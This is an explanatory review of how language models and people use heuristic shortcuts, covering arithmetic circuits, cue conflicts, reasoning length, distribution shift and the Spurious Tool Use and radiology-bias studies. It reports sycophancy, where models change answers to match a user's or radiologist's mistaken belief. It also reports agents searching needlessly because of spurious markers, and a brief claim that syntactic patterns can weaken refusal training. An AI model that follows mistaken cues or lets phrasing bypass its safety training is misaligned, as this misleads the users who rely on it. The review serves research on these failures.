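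To check that the rules produced the model's answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model often still answered correctly because other rules supported the answer. The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong, although no fewer rules applied to them.

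#### General methods built from partial rules

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found something closer to a general method in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons form groups that each track the sum on a repeating scale, such as its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

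Like the heuristics, each group alone leaves many answers possible, but together the groups can solve sums that were never in the training data. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as a reason to trust the model on new addition problems, provided that the same circuit still produces the answer. That condition matters in the month questions, where Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time with offsets of up to a year. Most errors came when the answer had to wrap past December. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal sum from wrongly answered month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to find the month.

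In the same experiment, a transferred 14 sometimes came out as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds for months, weekdays and hours because those sums are always small. If so, the omission is harmless on the model's usual inputs, which never require that information.

The format of a problem can also affect how well a model uses its arithmetic rules. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama models share a core set of neurons across symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the unfamiliar format activates the shared neurons poorly. This may be weaker evidence than the figure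 suggests, because these neurons are late in the network and may already carry the answer.

#### When two cues disagree

To compare two lengths in different units, a model could look only at the numbers or only at the units. Either shortcut gives the right answer for 110 m and 1.2 cm, because 110 m has both the larger number and the larger unit. The shortcuts disagree for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 cm has the larger number but 1.2 m has the larger unit. The numbers differ by a factor of about 92 and the units by a factor of 100, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

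Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen and Olmo models on comparing quantities. Errors clustered where the number and unit cues nearly cancelled each other out. Close comparisons might be hard for any method, so the clustering alone doesn't prove that the models used separate cues. Sasaki and colleagues therefore examined one model's preferences in the closest metric comparisons. Which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 76% of the variation in those preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The true difference varied little among these questions, so it couldn't have explained much, but the 76% is still good evidence that the model used the cues. The seven models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much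 larger ones.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably 18 current models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model attempted every question six times, and the researchers used these results to estimate how often it would get all sixteen answers right if it attempted each question in a family four times.

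The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got all sixteen attempts at a family's four questions right in 86% of families, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable because one error fails the whole family. With a 2.2% error rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed only about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random. It did much better because it repeatedly missed the same few questions. In most families where one of the leading models failed, it failed on one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

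We would expect this if a surface detail triggered a shortcut, since the task stays the same and only details change, but a variant can also be harder to see. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 16% of the failures, counting each model's failure on a question once, an object was partly hidden or overlapped. A model that miscounts overlapping keys may have followed a cue, such as the usual number of keys on a ring, or it may have failed to separate the shapes. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations the way the car-wash pairs distinguished between distance and constraint.

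A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, looks much more like shortcut use. In these, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. The percentages are approximate because the judge, Claude Fable 5.2, was one of the tested models and read only one failed response from each model on each question.

Reasoning seems to correct many quick answers to text problems but to help little once a model has misread a picture. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning for Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of perfect families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. The effect varied greatly between models, and Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both reasoning levels.

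These figures don't estimate accuracy in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong in four attempts. They also checked that people could solve the original questions, and individual raters were right 90.8% of the time on the originals in the final set. The raters weren't asked to answer four times or to solve the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

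### Ordinary conversation and trick questions

Research on human language suggests why fallible shortcuts can suit conversation. According to the "good-enough" theories of Fernanda Ferreira and others, people often interpret a sentence only as precisely as their purpose requires. Readers sometimes take "The professor bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the professor, because that is what usually happens. The shortcut saves effort, and people can read more closely when they need to, as in proofreading. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, argue on these grounds that it is too hasty to treat a model's heuristics simply as a flaw.

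In their own experiment, 304 English speakers read one to three statements, then answered a yes-or-no question from memory. They answered correctly 96.7% of the time when the answer was "yes" but only 76.5% when it was "no". The "no" questions reused the words of a statement in different roles, such as asking whether the ball kicked the boy after a statement that the boy kicked the ball. People apparently tended to say "yes" when the words matched, which is the cue that HANS exposes in language models. Accuracy on the "no" questions fell to 67.3% when people had three statements to remember. Whether a statement was plausible made little difference, so the results support shallow reading under load more than the dog-and-professor explanation.

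Half of those questions were conflict items for word matching, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation, where people rarely swap "the boy" and "the ball" to trick someone. A misreading in conversation also tends to do little harm, because the other person can correct it. There is less chance of correction when a model acts on its reading without first checking with the user.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, likewise describe fast, intuitive processing as essential for people's everyday functioning, but their test consists of questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The intuitive answer for the price of the camera is $0.40, but the correct answer is $0.20. Subtracting the two numbers would be correct if the potato cost $1, as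 in most questions about shopping. This test is a hostile environment because the researchers chose the items so that the usual cue would mislead.

A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 80% of 150 such problems and the right answer to 5%. People got 38% right, and GPT-4 got 96% right. GPT-4 still got 88% right when the prompt told it to answer without explaining, so written reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

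Hagendorff and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could learn new shortcuts for the trick questions. One type asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. The right answer is the time stated in the question. After GPT-3 was given two solved examples, its accuracy on this type rose from 2% to 92%. Repeating the stated time works very well when every question is a trick of this kind, but it would fail on a version altered so that the time does change, like the altered puzzles in Humanity's First Exam.

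#### Why tests and ordinary traffic give different impressions

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on inputs where the cue doesn't mislead, *b* its accuracy on conflict items, and *c* the share of conflict items. Then:

accuracy = *a* − *c*(*a* − *b*)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 30% on conflict items (*b*) and 98% on all other inputs (*a*). It would score 30% on a test made entirely of conflict items, but its accuracy would be 96.6% in a deployment where they are 2% of the inputs. The test measures the weakness correctly but greatly understates how often the model is right in that deployment.

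For the same reason, the weakness is hard to see in ordinary traffic. A second model that got 90% of the conflict items right would score 97.8% in the same deployment, only 1.2 points more than the first. An operator who checked 100 random answers from the first model would find about three errors, and on average only one or two of them would be on conflict items. About 13% of such samples would contain no conflict items.

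## When do fewer cues or less reasoning give better answers?

A shortcut usually seems to reduce a model's work but cause some errors on conflict items. Some psychologists claim that doing less can also make answers more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, separate two reasons for using a simple rule. In an accuracy-effort trade-off, the simple rule is less accurate but saves time. In a less-is-more effect, additional information or computation beyond some point lowers accuracy, even if it takes no extra time or effort.

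For a language model, "less" could mean fewer cues, less context or fewer reasoning steps. A rule uses fewer cues if it ignores some of the available features, and a model has less context if its prompt contains less text. A model that uses fewer reasoning steps has the same information but writes less about it before answering. Evidence about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others. For example, a proof that two cues predict better than nine doesn't show that two reasoning steps are better than nine, because extra steps add no new observations.

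Long reasoning can lower accuracy because it contains mistakes, in which case a model that made none would lose nothing by reasoning longer. In the best-understood less-is-more effects, however, the longer procedure does worse even when carried out perfectly. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "less-is-more" more loosely. Their examples include expert golfers who putt worse with unlimited time than with three seconds, which looks more like a failure of execution.

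### The recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego, although about half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio. Those Germans could use the recognition heuristic: if you recognize only one of two objects, infer that it has the higher value. The Americans could not use it because they recognized both cities.

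Suppose a test contains every possible pair from *N* objects, and the person taking it recognizes *n* of them. The recognition validity α is the share of right answers when the person recognizes exactly one object and chooses it. The knowledge validity β is the share of right answers when the person recognizes both and has to rely on other knowledge. When the person recognizes neither, a guess is right half the time. The expected accuracy is:

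f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · (N − n)/(N − 1) · α + (N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · ½ + n/N · (n − 1)/(N − 1) · β

Each term in the formula is the share of pairs of one kind multiplied by the accuracy on those pairs. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6.

| | Youngest sister | Middle sister | Eldest sister |
|---|---|---|---|
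| Cities recognized | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Pairs with one recognized city (80% right) | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Pairs with no recognized city (50% right) | 4,950 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Pairs with two recognized cities (60% right) | 0 | 1,225 | 4,950 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 67.6% | 60% |

The best possible score with these values is 68.1%, for someone who recognizes 60 cities. If α and β stay constant, a less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β.

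The eldest sister does worse because recognition no longer helps her discriminate between the cities. Its discrimination rate has fallen from about 50% to zero, so she relies on knowledge with a validity of 0.6 instead of a cue with a validity of 0.8. Additional knowledge hurts her only because it removes a better cue. If she remembered which names she had heard first or most often, she might do as well as her sister.

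The effect doesn't require constant validities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a person who learned the names of 83 German cities in order of fame, based on a survey of 67 students in Chicago. In one version, the person also learned two good cues about each recognized city: whether it had hosted an exposition and whether it had a major-league soccer team. Knowing all 83 cities and both cues gave fewer right answers than recognizing only 23 cities. With nine cues, the effect nearly disappeared.

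The evidence that people use recognition is stronger than the evidence that knowing more makes them less accurate. When 22 American students compared German cities, on average 90% of their choices agreed with the recognition heuristic where it applied. In an often-cited study of English soccer, Turkish students who knew little about the teams predicted 63% of results correctly, close to but still below the 66% for better-informed British students. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) reports that many people consistently follow recognition even when other cues contradict it. Anyone who can make a name familiar could easily exploit such people.

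Like the eldest sister, a large language model usually can't use recognition to choose between two names, because its training text mentions nearly every city, company and journal a user is likely to ask about. It could still use a graded cue, such as how often a name appeared in that text, but the formula doesn't cover that case because it treats recognition as all or nothing.

### Take-the-best

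A second simple rule ignores cues that the decision-maker already has. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a decision tree for heart-attack patients that asks at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 is at high risk, regardless of the other measurements. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk. For an older patient, the classification depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used all the measurements.

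Take-the-best applies the same idea to choosing which of two options has the higher value:

1. Look through the cues in order of validity, starting with the best.
2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes between the options.
3. Choose the option that this cue favors, and ignore all the other cues.

Whether ignoring weaker cues reduces accuracy depends on how the cues compare in strength. Suppose three independent cues have validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Their odds of being right are 9 to 1, 2.33 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the last two both contradict the first, their combined odds are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 to 1, which is too low to outweigh 9 to 1. The second cue also outweighs the third, so looking at every cue would never change the choice. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's version of this condition, the logarithm of each cue's odds must be greater than the sum of the logarithms for all weaker cues.

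The condition fails with validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The first cue has odds of 4 to 1, but the other two together have odds of 5.4 to 1. When those two both contradict the first cue, they are right about 58% of the time, so take-the-best makes the worse choice.

When the condition holds, take-the-best is as accurate as a rule that weighs every cue correctly, and it takes less work. This isn't a less-is-more effect, because accuracy doesn't improve. The simpler rule can be more accurate only if the more complex rule weighs the cues incorrectly.

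### Bias and variance

In practice, nobody knows the correct weights, and a person or program has to estimate them from examples. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain less-is-more effects through the resulting errors. If a method learned the same task from many different samples of examples, its expected error would have three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the rules the method would learn from different samples. Variance is how much those rules would differ from each other. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits accidents of the particular sample, which increases its variance.

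Gigerenzer and Brighton generated samples of 30 noisy temperature readings from a cubic curve and fitted polynomials to them. A quadratic is too simple to match the cubic, so it is always biased, while a polynomial of degree 10 can reproduce the true curve and has no bias. The quadratic still predicted new temperatures better, because the degree-10 polynomial changed so much from sample to sample.

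The same problem affects rules that weigh cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a study in which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each cue, and with tallying, which weights all cues equally. They used 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, and fitted each method to half the data before testing it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better than tallying did, but on average across the problems it predicted the second half less accurately than either tallying or take-the-best. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per choice, while regression used 7.7.

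These are less-is-more effects in the strict sense. The regression was calculated correctly, and its extra cues were relevant and took no effort to obtain. It did worse because the samples were too small to estimate accurately how much weight each cue should get. The advantage of using fewer cues therefore depends on the amount of data, and Gigerenzer and Brighton expect it mainly where observations are few or noisy.

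Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more demanding version that orders cues by how useful they are once earlier cues have failed to decide. The simpler version predicted better in an artificial environment with highly redundant cues. It predicted worse in another, where the cues were uncorrelated and each outweighed all later ones, although it had no bias there. In both cases, almost all of the difference came from variance. So even where take-the-best loses nothing with known validities, an operator can't assume it will do well with validities estimated from a sample.

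### Does the argument apply to a language model's context?

The theory of bias and variance concerns learning from limited data. A deployed language model has already learned from a very large amount of text, and a longer prompt usually doesn't change its weights. The theory applies more directly to a small set of examples in the prompt. For instance, GPT-3 learned to repeat the stated time from two solved examples, which couldn't show whether that rule held in general. Different examples might have taught it another rule. In such cases, a simple instruction could work better than a few examples. The theory also applies to an operator who estimates the validities of 20 cues from 50 past cases.

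Irrelevant context can also lower accuracy because the model may treat it as a cue. Suppose a question has four options, and a hint multiplies the odds of the answer it suggests by 2.7, as in the earlier example. Without a hint, the model gives the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. A hint chosen at random suggests a wrong answer three times in four, and accuracy in those cases falls to about 60%. When the hint is right, accuracy rises to 86%. Average accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%.

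This example is a calculation, not a measurement, and the loss would be smaller for a model that is already very confident. Either removing the hint or giving it no weight would help, and an ideal reasoner would lose nothing by reading it. The middle sister's advantage is different because, under the formula's assumptions, the eldest already makes the best use of what she knows.

### When more reasoning helps and when it adds mistakes

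Written reasoning often corrects shortcuts. In the results described earlier, it helped a lot with counting letters and, in Gemini 4 Carbon, with mathematics, but much less with pictures. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. Stechly and colleagues found that more steps made a model perform worse on planning tasks where it couldn't check its own work.

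Accumulated error is one possible explanation. If each step had an independent 98% chance of being right and the answer required every step, three steps would give the right answer 94% of the time and 15 steps only 74%. Real chains of thought are less fragile because a model can notice a mistake and go back. Still, accumulated error can make longer reasoning less accurate. This is not a less-is-more effect in the strict sense, because extra steps would do no harm if every step were right.

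Reasoning can also shift a model's default answer. For example, listing conditions first made GPT-5.4 apply more constraints that didn't exist. A test with only constrained questions would have missed this.

### The theory behind "Free Energy Heuristics"

Bogdan argues that reasoning should stop early when a reasoner doesn't know how reliable its own evidence is. The argument uses active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent tries to minimize a quantity called expected free energy. In Bogdan's version, the benefit of looking at the *k*-th cue is:

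ΔG(k) = I(k) − C(k)

Here *I*(*k*) is the information the cue is expected to give about the question, and *C*(*k*) is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about its own reliability, which Bogdan counts as a cost. *I*(*k*) shrinks as cues accumulate, since later cues mostly repeat what the agent already knows. If the agent is very unsure of its reliability, *C*(*k*) eventually exceeds *I*(*k*), and the agent should stop.

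The theorem depends on treating *C*(*k*) as a penalty. An agent that optimizes only for accuracy has no reason to do so, because learning how reliable its evidence is would usually help it weigh that evidence. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would not hold if the agent maximized expected utility instead. The theorem therefore shows when stopping early minimizes free energy, but concluding that stopping early also makes answers more accurate requires a further assumption.

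The simplified model that Bogdan uses to introduce the idea also has a mathematical problem. In this model, cues are yes-or-no signals and the agent is unsure of the prior probability that the answer is yes. Bogdan reports a numerical search over 1,875 settings in which the best policy was to stop after one cue in 40 cases, and to use either no cues or all of them in the rest. By the formula above, using fewer cues can never be strictly better in this model. The cues are related to the prior probability only through the answer itself, so by the data-processing inequality, a cue can't carry more information about the probability than about the answer. *C*(*k*) therefore never exceeds *I*(*k*), and the search results are probably a numerical error. This objection doesn't apply to the main model, because the noise in its cues depends directly on the uncertain reliability.

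Bogdan also proves that the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue outweighs all later ones combined. Gigerenzer and Brighton list this inequality as a condition for take-the-best to be optimal. When it holds, an agent that used every cue would also make the same choices, so the match doesn't show that stopping early improves accuracy.

Bogdan applies the theory to language models by treating each reasoning step as a cue. This is a considerable leap because each sentence in a chain of thought comes from the same prompt and model as the one before, so it doesn't add new evidence the way a patient's age does after a blood pressure reading.

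### Seven models and five lengths of reasoning

The experiment can be informative even if the theory is wrong. Bogdan tested three Qwen2.5 models, Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions about how much to reason, for 7,875 responses in all.

Bogdan classed 31 of the questions as having no determinable answer: 20 forecasts about unprecedented events, nine questions about invented things and two strategic decisions. A response to these 31 counted as right only if the model chose "cannot be determined" from the listed options. The other 14 questions were controls with definite answers, six in arithmetic and eight in probability.

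| Instruction | Right on uncertain questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a length limit | 62.1% |

The four reasoning conditions averaged 12.7 points below the direct answers, compared with a drop of only 1.7 points on the controls. Bogdan's main estimate of 17.3 points comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between language models, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The result easily met Bogdan's preregistered criterion, which required a drop of more than six points and at least a 95% probability that reasoning did more harm on the uncertain questions than on the controls.

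Most of the drop occurs between answering directly and reasoning in at most three steps. Going from three steps to about 15 lowers the score by only another 2.1 points. This is fairly good evidence that asking for any written reasoning changed the answers, but weak evidence that long reasoning is worse than short reasoning.

Some models' scores on the controls also changed more than the small average drop suggests. Phi-3.5 lost more than 20 points on these questions, which have definite answers, when it reasoned. The other six models must therefore have gained over a point on average, and two of the Qwen models did improve.

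#### Is "cannot be determined" the right answer?

A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score 100% on the uncertain questions. The score therefore measures how often a model declines to answer, and it could fall simply because reasoning made the models more willing to commit to an answer. The control questions can't rule this out because they require numerical answers. A better control would be an answerable question in the same format, with "cannot be determined" among the options. The car-wash pairs served the same purpose.

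One of the benchmark's example questions asks whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. "No" is a reasonable forecast, even though nobody can be certain, but it would be wrong under Bogdan's answer key. Another question describes five companies deciding whether to join a safety standard while a regulator's plans are unknown. Each company has to choose, even if it can't calculate which option is better. In a pilot, Mistral 7B always chose "cannot be determined" for this question when it answered directly and never did when it reasoned. It isn't obvious that the direct answers were better.

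A third example defines an invented type of sequence, the "fnobel", by an inequality, then asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel "of order 1". The sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" is a defensible answer, although the example never defines "order". In the pilot, longer reasoning moved Mistral toward "cannot be determined", and Bogdan treated this as an improvement.

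Bogdan first illustrates harmful reasoning with open ethical dilemmas, such as which of two patients should receive the only ventilator, but the main experiment included none of them. Bogdan originally planned for three experts to rate the coherence of such answers on a five-point scale, with a median of at least 3 counting as right, but postponed 46 questions that needed expert ratings. The 17.3-point estimate therefore does not measure whether long reasoning makes ethical advice less coherent.

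#### How far the result extends

The three Qwen models account for most of the effect. Relative to the controls, asking them to reason cut the odds of a right answer on the uncertain questions by a factor of 9 to 19. The odds fell by factors of about 2.4 for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. The result for Mistral was inconclusive, and for Phi-3.5 the odds rose by a factor of about 2.7. Bogdan suggests that capable models are more vulnerable, but the two most capable models showed a weaker effect than the Qwen models. A peculiarity of the Qwen family would explain the pattern about as well. None of the seven models was a specialized reasoning model.

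It is also less certain than the headline result implies that the effect would hold for new questions. In a check that allowed reasoning to affect each question differently, the probability of the predicted effect fell to 93.5%, just below the registered threshold. This check is especially relevant for generalizing beyond these 45 questions.

When Bogdan analyzed the number of steps the models actually wrote, the result reversed, with more steps going with more right answers on the uncertain questions, relative to the controls. Bogdan replies that the model determines how many steps it writes, so the number partly reflects how a particular attempt is going. This reply is sound, because Bogdan set the instruction independently of the model's progress, which makes a difference between instructions better evidence of cause and effect. When Bogdan used the assigned instruction to correct for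 this, the estimated effect of more steps became negative again. But the correction relies on the same differences between instructions as the main result, so it isn't independent support. It also assumes that the instructions affect answers only through the number of steps, and this may be wrong because the direct instruction also tells the model to write a single line and nothing else, which might itself encourage a cautious choice.

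#### Departures from the registered plan

Before collecting the main data, Bogdan added the two frontier models and changed the main variable from the number of steps written to the assigned instruction. Neither change raises much suspicion, since Bogdan couldn't have made it in response to the main results.

Two later changes to the plan limit what the experiment can show. First, Bogdan replaced the expert ratings with "cannot be determined" as the right answer. Second, Bogdan sorted questions by category instead of by a measured uncertainty score. The score would have combined how much a model's answers varied across phrasings, how much they varied across repeated attempts, and how far its stated confidence differed from its accuracy, but the experiment never collected the confidence ratings. It therefore compared forecasts and invented scenarios with arithmetic and probability, without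 measuring the uncertainty that the theory proposes as the cause. Three of the seven planned robustness checks needed the score, so Bogdan couldn't run them.

#### Is it a less-is-more effect?

If "cannot be determined" is the right answer, Bogdan's result fits Gigerenzer and Brighton's broad definition, since the models did more computation and gave fewer right answers. But Gigerenzer and Brighton's explanation for such effects doesn't apply here, because the models weren't estimating cue weights from a small sample and the longer responses didn't use more evidence. A model that reasoned well about an unanswerable question would conclude that it was unanswerable, however many steps it took. To the extent that the drop reflects worse answers at all, it happened because these models reasoned badly, and better training might fix that without shortening the reasoning.

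## What happens when the inputs change and nobody means to deceive?

The evidence that a shortcut works comes from past inputs, whether an operator counted them or a training procedure fitted a model to them. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the model receives in use. It can happen without anyone meaning to deceive, such as when a company enters a new market, customers start writing shorter messages, or an engineer leaves a network connection open.

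### Three effects on a shortcut

Suppose a model chooses between two options and guesses when the cue favors neither. If *d* is the cue's discrimination rate and *v* its validity, the model's advantage over guessing is:

accuracy − ½ = *d*(*v* − ½)

A shift can make the cue rarer, as it did at the support desk whose customers wrote very short requests. This lowers *d*, so the advantage shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative. A shift can also make conflict items more common, which lowers *v*, as in the month when the invoice page broke. The shortcut still beats guessing as long as *v* stays above one half.

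If *v* falls below one half, the cue now predicts the opposite answer. Suppose the company moves all billing questions to a separate website. After that, 90 in 100 customers who mention invoices to the support desk need a technician, mostly because their invoice page won't load. A model that keeps sending these customers to billing is right 10% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

These changes need different remedies. A model whose cue has become rare needs another cue. A reversed cue is still very informative, since the opposite rule would be right 90% of the time, but the operator has to know it has reversed. Overall accuracy may not show which change has occurred, since the short requests and the broken invoice page lowered it by about the same amount.

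### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Grammar is one cue that can mislead in this way. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies whether models associate a subject area with the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb.

The researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works, and gave each subject area its own sentence patterns. They kept the wording vague, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words wouldn't reveal the subject. They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such sentences and tested them on five versions:

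- **Exact:** the wording used in training, such as "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonyms:** "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- **Antonyms:** "Where is Paris undefined?"
- **Random words with the same parts of speech:** "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- **Paraphrase with a different pattern:** "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

They also tested facts from one area in sentence patterns from another. For example, they put a place and its country in a pattern used only for genres during training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models.

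| | Pattern of the same area | Pattern of another area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

In the first three rows, accuracy fell by between 0.37 and 0.54 when the pattern came from another area. Size did not prevent the drop, since the largest model had the biggest one on the exact wording. Antonyms barely lowered accuracy within an area, which suggests that the pattern mattered more than the words.

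This is good evidence that models learn such a cue when it is available, but weaker evidence that they rely on it over meaning. The wording in training was so vague that it carried almost no information about which fact to give, and the pattern was one of the few other signs. The nonsense question about Paris is also unrepresentative of the results, since the models usually failed on random words.

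Shaib and colleagues then tested models they hadn't trained, using instructions from a public training set. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with patterns from the same area and 0.48 with patterns from other areas. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. The team calls the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data.

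The method probably also exaggerates the gap. It counts a pattern as in the same area if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as in another area if the model failed. Models tend to do worse on slight variations of prompts they have already failed, whatever the reason. Zewe reported in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* (MIT News) that even the most powerful models can make this mistake, but the experiments included no reasoning models.

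The same association can weaken safety training, because a model is sometimes less likely to refuse a harmful request phrased in a pattern from harmless data.

### Agents that search because of a marker

A cue can also change the steps an agent takes to reach an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use web search and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior in attempts that earn a reward, and rewarded only correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, which search helped answer, and half were mathematical, which Python helped answer. They added a marker to every factual question, such as a line giving the source as "WEB_INDEX_742". The marker always appeared on the questions where search helped, but it wasn't the reason search helped.

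After training, the researchers put the same marker on mathematics questions. On grade-school problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% without the marker to 40.1% with it. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only final answers would barely have revealed the change. On harder problems, the search rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%.

Markers that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect after appearing with the mathematics questions in training. They changed Python use on factual questions by −0.3 to +5.2 points. The largest change was close to the 4.1-point change for the same marker in a model trained without it.

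Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% in mathematics. The model had learned a successful habit of searching, which the marker could trigger, but it had not learned to use Python as successfully.

To check whether the programming markers were simply weaker cues, the researchers swapped them with the search-like markers. Programming markers on the factual training questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search-like markers on the mathematics questions didn't clearly increase needless Python use. It therefore seems the model must have learned the task and the marker's wording must suit the tool.

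The second condition has better support. The experiment contains only one task the model learned and one it didn't, and these differ in many other ways. Each result also comes from a single training run. A more direct test would be to train the model until it had mastered the mathematics, then check whether the programming markers took effect.

The association didn't have to be perfect for the habit to form. When the marker was instead an instruction to put the answer between tags, needless searches on the harder problems rose by 12 to 22 points if at least 80% of the marked training questions were factual, but by at most 2.1 points if 70% or less were. Having another model judge each tool call and subtracting from the reward if the call was unnecessary reduced the marker's effect to almost nothing without lowering accuracy.

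### Beliefs that users state in good faith

Users often provide cues themselves. Someone who asks whether a rash is shingles has already suggested an answer, and a model that agrees may have followed the suggestion or reached the same conclusion on its own. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief and doesn't count agreement that would have happened anyway.

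#### A radiologist's mistaken suggestion

Experts can mislead a model in the same way. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2026 study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues. They gave ten models 400 four-option questions in the style of a radiology board exam. They then added a confident, expert-sounding statement, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, or a striking but misleading fact.

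| | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No added cue | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so confusion alone would have lowered the models' accuracy only to about 25%. On the image questions, they scored below that with every added cue, so the cues must have led them toward particular wrong answers.

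Dietrich notes that a radiologist could write such a prompt inadvertently by building an assumption into a question. The study used only misleading assumptions, but in practice many would be right. Suppose a radiologist's suggestion is right 80% of the time, and the models answer 95% of image questions correctly when it is right and 14.6% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy would be about 79%, which is much better than the 59.5% they score without a suggestion but slightly worse than the radiologist's own 80%. As a second opinion, they would correct only about one in seven of the radiologist's mistakes.

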